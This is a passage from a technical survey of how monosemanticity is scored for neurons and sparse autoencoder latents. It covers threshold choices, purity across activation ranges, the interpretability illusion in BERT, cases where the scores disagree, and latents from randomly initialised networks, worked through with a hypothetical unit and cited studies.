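Filus and Pokuciński, in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, use each latent's mean activation in training as its firing threshold. U's mean over all 1,000 passages is 0.26, so this rule gives the same firing set as a threshold of 0. If the threshold were instead U's mean over the 100 passages on which it fires, 2.6, the firing set would exclude the sport passages. They give a latent with an empty firing set a score of 0, but average only over latents with non-zero scores. If 400 of an SAE's 1,000 latents had empty firing sets and the rest had non-zero scores averaging 0.10, the reported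 average would be 0.10 instead of 0.06.

Selecting a fixed number of top examples becomes stricter as the collection grows. U's top 100 passages have a purity of 0.80. In a collection ten times as large with the same proportions, U would fire on 800 law passages at strength 3, and its top 100 would have a purity of 1.00.

Sampling from every tenth of the activations, as Paulo and colleagues do for fuzzing, shows where the impurity lies. U's lowest two tenths are all sport and the other eight are all law. Neither this method nor DAME can be used on latents that fire too rarely to fill the bins. Bins of equal width would give U a different average, 0.50, because one bin would hold its 20 activations of 1 and another its 80 activations of 3.

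Weighting by strength avoids a threshold, but it still requires choosing how much strong activations should count. Weighting by the square of the activation, for example, would raise U's figure from 0.92 to 0.97. The separability score of Fereidouni and colleagues also has no threshold.

### Purity at each activation level

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) measured how purity changes with activation for a latent that fires on Arabic script. The latent came from an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a one-layer language model. They chose Arabic script partly because it can be recognized from its characters alone. It makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5.

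Arabic script makes up 25% of the weak activations, about 190 times its share of the training data, so these activations are far from random. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the activations by strength, Arabic script accounted for most of the total.

The results for a DNA latent were similar. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences, although this would also happen one time in 20 if only 74% of such examples were DNA. At lower activations, the automatic test for DNA was often negative. However, the test misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation, so labelling errors probably account for some of the apparent impurity.

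Abstract concepts don't allow such simple tests. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore took about 1,000 activations of each of four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each text matched the latent's description. The texts with strong activations all matched closely, and the match worsened as activation fell. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also fired weakly on other bridges and monuments. The four latents were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so these results don't show how specific a typical latent is.

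*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* agrees that very strong activations of this latent correspond to the bridge, but objects that a feature is more than its highest-activating examples. The objection matters most to someone who treats any activation as a sign of the bridge, because for someone who acts only on strong activations, the relevant figure is purity above a high threshold.

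### Explanations for five activation ranges

The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to all the non-zero ones. They sort each unit's activations into five clusters by strength, then find a formula of up to three concepts with a high IoU for each cluster. These are their averages for the last layer of ResNet-18:

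| Activation range | IoU | Purity for the formula | Units with a "default" label | Predictions changed by masking the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0% | 13.8% |

The weakest activations get the best scores because their formulas are usually combinations such as "black or blue or grey", which apply to a large part of almost any photograph. In the weakest range, 54% of the activated area matches the formula, and the activated area covers 34% of the area the formula describes. A formula that applied to 54% of the pixels and an unrelated activated area covering 34% of them would give the same two figures, with an IoU of 0.26.

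La Rosa and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks and got this kind of label in every range. They therefore call such labels "default" and the ranges that receive them "unspecialized". In a network without ReLU, where activations can be negative, the unspecialized range is in the middle, around zero.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) concludes from this kind of comparison that explanation quality gives no reason to ignore weaker activations. That conclusion relies too heavily on averages that the default labels inflate. On ResNet-18, the five ranges average an IoU of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method, but the strongest range alone has an IoU of only 0.09.

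Above the unspecialized range, many units become more specific as their activation rises. One unit detects streets in increasingly specific settings. Another has unrelated labels in different activation ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the strongest activations.

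Five labels offer more chances of a mismatch than one, so the increase doesn't show that weaker activations are more mixed. If a unit independently had a 31% chance of looking polysemantic in each range, 84% of units would look polysemantic in at least one. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that these judgements are subjective.

Masking even the weakest range of activations, which is nearly always unspecialized, changed 9.7% of the network's predictions. The masking results therefore show that weak activations affect predictions, but not that they represent concepts.

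The threshold also affects what kind of concept a unit seems to detect. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered the cut-off from the top 0.5% towards the top 50%, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. In their data, colours and objects cover similar areas on average, so area can't fully explain the shift.

### Different concepts in different ranges

A single threshold works best if a unit becomes more specific as it fires more strongly. Haider and colleagues, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, instead give each concept a range with both a lower and an upper limit. If a neuron's activations on a concept have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the range is

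$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

where $\tau$ sets the width. For U, a narrow range around 3 contains only law and one around 1 contains only sport, so both have a purity of 1.00.

The ranges are less pure when the distributions overlap. Suppose two equally common concepts produce bell curves of the same width, with means two standard deviations apart. With $\tau = 1$, the range for one concept includes 68% of its own examples and 16% of the other's, for a purity of 0.81. With $\tau = 2.5$, the value that Fereidouni and colleagues used when they tested this approach, the range includes 99% of its own examples and 69% of the other's, and the purity falls to 0.59.

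Haider and colleagues read news texts that activated two Llama neurons at different strengths. One neuron was mainly associated with science and technology. Texts near the middle of its activation distribution were about microchips, those near the top mixed technology with business, and those near the bottom included sport and world affairs. If this pattern is typical, purity is highest in the middle of the distribution, and raising the threshold past that point lowers purity. But Haider and colleagues show only three texts at each level for each neuron.

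By contrast, *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that a neuron's categories overlap across activation levels instead of occupying separate ranges, and that the tokens become more alike as activation rises. The results may differ because Haider and colleagues classify whole texts from a few labelled classes, whereas the other study groups individual tokens. It would be unwise to assume either pattern for a new unit until someone compares both methods on the same neurons.

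### Noise or a second meaning

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations are less specific. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or other features might interfere because their directions overlap. The written description might also be slightly wrong.

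We can test for random noise by checking how the stray activations are distributed across topics. If U's 20 strays were equally likely to fall on sport, music or medicine, the chance of all 20 falling on the same topic, as they did, would be less than one in a billion. U's weak activations are therefore not random noise, but they could still come from interference. Suppose the network has a feature that is active at strength 10 on passages about sporting disputes, and its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction U reads. U would then receive an input of 1 from the feature on each of those passages, even if no later layer used U's activation as a sign of sport.

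Retraining from a different starting point can help identify such accidents. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model and SAE, and found a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent. The new latent was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. This suggests that some of the first latent's weak activations came from that particular training run, though it doesn't show whether the language model or the SAE was responsible.

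A more direct test is to set only the weak activations to zero. Templeton and colleagues report that this can make latents more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. But reconstruction error is a poor test for a second meaning. U's 20 sport activations of 1 contribute 20 to the sum of its squared activations, and its 80 activations of 3 contribute 720, so removing the sport activations would delete only 2.7% of the total, even if the network relied on them. A better test would be to remove them and check whether the network's answers about sport change more than they do after random changes of equal size.

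### The interpretability illusion

The text that most strongly activates a unit may share one theme in one data set and a different theme in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, an early language model. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four data sets through the model, randomly selected neurons from its last layer, and examined the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

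The sentences that most activated neuron 221, which seemed easy to interpret at first, followed different patterns in different data sets. Among questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they included characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Across the four data sets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

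Annotators judged the lists without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions and 14% of the lists of random sentences. A coherent list of top examples is therefore not evidence that the neuron itself is a meaningful unit, at least in this layer. Bau and colleagues got a very different result in AlexNet, where rotating the activations removed most of the detectors, but they compared units with fixed labels instead of asking people to find a pattern.

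Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. Each data set occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so its most extreme sentences come from a different region. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a theme. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for dozens of neurons, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

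Differences in threshold contribute too. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten sentences from two data sets, the two lists' activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one list activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other, so "top ten" corresponded to different activation levels in different data sets. For unit U, the top 20 passages would all be about sport in a collection of sport reports and all about law in a legal collection. Applying a threshold of 2 to both would show that the sport passages activate U only weakly.

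Some patterns held across data sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted common words in each. Within any one data set, the word's count rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four data sets, but that is still far more than expected by chance. These trends are measured over the whole activation range, so they can show a consistent meaning that isn't apparent from the top ten sentences.

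### What to report with a score

A threshold rule should be precise enough for someone else to apply. "Above the mean" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies whether the mean includes zeros. For "the top 0.5%", they need to specify the dataset and whether the percentage is of tokens, pixels or whole passages. Researchers should choose the rule before looking at the scores, since U's purity ranges from 0.80 to 1.00 depending on which of the rules above they use.

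A curve of purity against threshold is more informative than a score at one threshold. It should use the same concept throughout and show the coverage and number of remaining inputs at each threshold. U's purity would rise from 0.80 to 1.00 at a threshold of 1, and its curve would end at 3, where no inputs remain. A separate curve for each data set would help expose an interpretability illusion.

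The sampling scheme can change the score because judges rarely read every input. Suppose a judge reads 20 of U's 80 strong activations and all 20 weak ones, and finds that all the strong passages are about law and none of the weak ones are. The unweighted purity is 0.50, but weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives the correct purity of 0.80. A reader can't make this correction without knowing how the researchers sampled the inputs.

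Researchers should also report how many silent units they left out and how they defined silence. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. An average over the largest SAE's active latents would cover only about a third of its dictionary. Some of the latents counted as dead may just fire rarely, because a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

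## Units on which the scores disagree

The scores for unit U range from poor to perfect. The table lists them beside the scores for two reference units, one that fires equally on all 1,000 passages and one that fires on exactly the 250 law passages. The last row uses assumed effects, because U's activations don't determine what removing it would do.

| Score | U | Fires equally on everything | Perfect law detector |
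|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Selectivity index | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept entropy (bits, lower is better) | 0.72 | 2 | 0 |
| Lifetime sparseness | 0.91 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Separability, zeros included | 0.33 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Separability, zeros left out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 of a single-unit probe | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1 |
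| MonoSemanticity score | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with the best one-topic description | 0.985 ("court rulings") | – | 1 ("law") |
| Share of removal damage that falls on law | 0.86 | 0.25 | 1 |

Some of these differences arise only because the scores use different scales. U has a MonoSemanticity score of 0.53 and a purity of 0.80, but a perfect law detector would score only 0.60 on MonoSemanticity. U is about four fifths of the way from the useless unit to the perfect one by MonoSemanticity, and about three quarters of the way by purity.

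The selectivity index is also a rescaled purity. If $w$ is the best class's share of the total activation and all $k$ classes are the same size, the index equals

$$\frac{kw - 1}{(k-2)w + 1}$$

With $k = 4$ and $w = 0.92$, this gives 0.95 for U. The share (0.92) is higher than the purity (0.80) for a different reason, which is that the share gives more weight to strong activations.

The largest gap between the scores comes from the 170 law passages on which U does not fire. These passages don't affect purity or entropy, but they lower coverage, IoU, F1, AUROC and the probe score. All of these figures are correct, but someone who wants to know what it means when U fires needs purity and entropy, while finding every law passage requires the other five.

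### Five invented units

The scores disagree more seriously when a unit is good in one respect and bad in another. The next table scores five invented units on the same passages. The labels are the four topics. The separability score includes zeros but is 1 for any unit active on only one topic, as in the work of Fereidouni and colleagues. The explanation score is the correlation that a perfect judge would get from the best available description.

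| Unit | Purity | Separability | Probe F1, best topic | MonoSemanticity | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels: 1 on law, 2 on sport, 3 on music, 4 on medicine | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Negation: fires on 25 negated passages in each topic | 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 at most | 0.22 | 1 |
| Two meanings: fires equally on 100 court rulings and 100 penalty shoot-outs | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1 |
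| Patchy: fires on 25 of the 250 law passages | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Law in, medicine out: fires on all law passages, promotes medical words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

**Four levels.** Purity and separability are both right about this neuron, because the topic can be read from its exact value but not from whether it is active. The probe gives it an F1 of 1 for law and for medicine, because one cut-off separates the lowest or highest level from the rest, and 0.86 for the two topics in between. Law does not count towards the MonoSemanticity score, because rescaling turns the neuron's lowest activation into zero. Different interventions would also give conflicting results. Setting the neuron to zero, a value it never takes, could damage the model's performance on all four topics, but changing a 4 to a 1 might cleanly replace medicine with law.

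Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, ran a test that would detect such levels in real latents. They showed Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same latent, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another tenth, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. It essentially never beat chance when the four came from the weak end, and was right only about 13% of the time when the fifth was strong.

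If a latent had a separate meaning at each activation level, this should be easy to detect in both directions. The lopsided result fits a simpler account, in which strong activations share a theme and weak ones are more varied. Paulo and Belrose conclude only that most of the latents can't be both monosemantic and binary (either on or off).

The negation latent's low scores are misleading if read as a sign that it has several meanings. Its MonoSemanticity score is the same as that of a unit that fires on everything. Adding one label, "negation", would raise its purity from 0.25 to 1. Removing the latent might affect only how the model processes negated sentences, but a specificity score based on accuracy in the four topics would show equal damage to all four.

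For a unit with two meanings, the explanation score differs from the other scores because the description can list both meanings. Zhang and Wang object to this, but *FADE* explicitly allows it. The probe's F1 depends on the label. It is 0.52 for "law" but would be 0.95 for "court rulings", because only one in nine of the other passages is a shoot-out.

When simulation and purity scores disagree, it can be hard to tell which one is misleading. Puri and colleagues took 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with published descriptions from an explainer that its developers had fine-tuned on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many of the neurons had high simulation scores but low purity, and purity was worse in the top tenth by simulation than in the whole sample. Purity rose considerably when Puri and colleagues wrote new descriptions for the same neurons, so at least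 part of the problem was the old descriptions rather than second meanings that simulation had missed.

### Pure latents that miss their concept

The patchy latent is pure by every measure computed only from the inputs it fires on, but it doesn't fire on 90% of law inputs. If it affects the model's answers only where it fires, removing it could reduce the model's accuracy on law by at most about a tenth. Oldfield and colleagues' distance would then be at least 0.90, close to the value of 1 for an expert that has no effect.

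Yes-or-no detection also overrates this latent. A judge who knows only the description "law" correctly identifies all 25 activating passages but wrongly expects the latent to fire on 225 of the 975 others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.88. In ordinary text, where law is rarer, false positives would barely lower the score.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common such latents are. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate it, but no description of it, and had the model write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They compared sensitivity with an automated explanation score for 2,061 of the roughly one million latents in a GemmaScope SAE.

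The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each latent was tested on ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent that responds to 80% of such texts would respond to five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. Chance can't explain the 23, because the same latent would respond to two or fewer out of ten less than 0.01% of the time.

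A low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that didn't match the examples. To check, Tian and colleagues had people rate 62 generated texts that had failed to activate well-explained latents, mixed with real activating texts and texts written for other latents. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, against 83% of the real ones. So in these cases both scores seem to be right, in that the latent fires on one recognizable kind of text but skips many texts of that kind. Absorption is one known cause of such skipping.

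Some latents show the opposite disagreement, with high sensitivity but a low explanation score. Tian and colleagues inspected these latents and found that most looked interpretable. They attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation.

The rates may not hold for other latents. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and dropped about four fifths of them because the latents fired too rarely or stopped firing when the texts were shortened. They note that this selection may favour simpler latents.

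Coverage and sensitivity both fall when a unit misses examples, but coverage is measured against somebody's label, while sensitivity is measured on new texts modelled on those that activate the unit. Sensitivity could therefore show whether U detects court rulings or is a poor detector of law in general. If U detects court rulings, newly written rulings should activate it nearly every time, despite its coverage of 0.32 for law. If U is a poor detector of law, the passages that activate it would share no narrower theme to copy, and many of the new passages would fail to activate it.

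### A trigger and a different effect

The latent that fires on law and promotes medical words rates highest on every score based on activations, but two intervention scores would disagree about it. If removing the latent harms only the model's answers about medicine, a score based on removal would rate it as perfectly specific. A score based on amplification would rate it poorly, because amplifying it would never produce the legal text that its description predicts.

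*FADE* measures the second property as faithfulness. If $R_0$ is the share of generated texts that contain the described concept when the unit is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any of the strengths tested, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Puri and colleagues compared two ways of describing GemmaScope latents, one based on the texts that activate a latent and one based on the tokens it promotes.

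| Basis of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Descriptions of a latent's effect predict the effect better than descriptions of its triggers do, but they predict the triggers worse. The differences are modest because many latents promote words related to the ones that activate them, though Arad and colleagues found that a close match on both sides is rare. When a latent's trigger and effect differ, both descriptions are valid and both are needed, so a single score for its meaning leaves one out.

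The difference matters when people choose latents to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested the usual method, which picks the latents whose activations are most strongly associated with a behaviour. It found across several tasks that this method doesn't reliably pick the most effective latents for steering.

### Coherence scores on the same latents

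The MonoSemanticity score and Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky score both measure how alike a latent's inputs are, so a disagreement between them is harder to attribute to a difference in what they measure. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports the rank correlation between the two scores across the latents of each SAE. The table groups the paper's 54 SAEs by the number of latents active on each image.

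| Active latents per image | DINOv3 | BLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.22 to 0.54 |
| 32 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.90 |

The only two DINOv3 correlations below 0.75 come from SAEs with 10 active latents. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to the high similarity of its vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's vectors don't change with the number of active latents, yet with 64 active latents its correlations are as high as DINOv3's. A small number of active latents may describe an image too coarsely.

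The choice of images probably also explains some of the disagreement. Filus and Pokuciński compared the Tversky score with both MonoSemanticity and the variance of the image vectors in each latent's firing set. For the CLIP SAEs with exactly 10 active latents, the correlation with variance was between −0.74 and −0.81, much stronger than the 0.47 to 0.54 correlation with MonoSemanticity. Both comparisons use CLIP's vectors, but the variance covers the same firing set as the Tversky score, whereas MonoSemanticity weights every image by activation.

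Two latents from a DINOv3 SAE illustrate the disagreement. The first latent's top-activating images show islands and musical instruments, and its Tversky score is 0.12. The second's show animals, textures, boats and food, and its Tversky score is 0.05. Both have MonoSemanticity scores of about 0.3, but the second latent's is slightly higher. Judged by those images, the Tversky score ranks the two correctly. But nine images per latent is a small sample. If most of the second latent's remaining images showed boats, a weighted average over all its images could justifiably be higher than the first latent's.

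Paulo and Belrose compared five scores on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model: intruder detection by a person, intruder detection by a language model, fuzzing, detection, and a similarity test. The similarity test uses a small text encoder to check whether a new text that activates the latent is closer to other activating texts than to texts that don't activate it.

| Correlation with | Intruder, person | Intruder, model | Fuzzing | Detection |
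|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of texts | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 | – |

With 56 latents, a correlation of 0.50 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so small differences in the table mean little, but the broad pattern makes sense. Fuzzing and intruder detection both mark the tokens on which the latent fires, and they agree well. The similarity and detection tests both depend on the text as a whole, and similarity agrees with detection more than with any other score. A latent for closing brackets would score well when the brackets are marked and badly when an encoder compares the texts' subjects.

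Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the standard and suspect that the similarity test underrates latents for this reason. The person and the language model agreed closely on the intruder task (0.84), so the task gives fairly stable results.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Explanation scores can also be high for latents that reflect no learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of the same models with random weights. They kept the trained token embeddings and randomized everything else in one version, randomized the embeddings too in another, and used the model from before its first training step as a third. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new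 random vector each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the descriptions, and scored fuzzing by AUROC. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlap, while the control is near chance. They report a wider gap between trained and randomized versions in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

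The control suggests that the scores depend on each word having a consistent vector. A random network turns the same word into similar vectors every time, so an SAE can still find a direction for that word. In the control, a word has no consistent vector, so the SAE has no such direction to find. Heap and colleagues argue that one step of a random network, multiplication by a random matrix $W$, preserves sparse structure. If an input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$, then $Wx = (WD)z$, which is the same sparse combination in new directions.

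Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. This measure, token entropy, is the activation-weighted concept entropy with tokens in place of topics, computed on the latent's strongest examples. In the trained models, token entropy rose from layer to layer as latents depended less on particular words. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise across layers.

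Among individual latents in the randomized versions of the largest model, those that fire on more kinds of token tend to have worse explanation scores. This trend is weaker in the trained model, where some latents have both high entropy and a high explanation score because one description covers the many different words they fire on. Heap and colleagues argue that only trained networks produce such latents.

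The explanation score is right about the random latents. A latent that fires on "tasks" does respond to that word, and it may be as monosemantic as any latent in a trained model. Token entropy is a rough measure of a different property, which Heap and colleagues call abstractness. It can't replace a score for monosemanticity, because a latent with low entropy can still have several meanings. One latent from the untrained model fires on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another, from a model with random weights, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Each has one trigger word but no single meaning, and a judge told to look for that word would still easily pick out the marked tokens.

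Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The result may also depend on the data. They cite a 2024 board-game study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more broadly whether SAEs beat random baselines.
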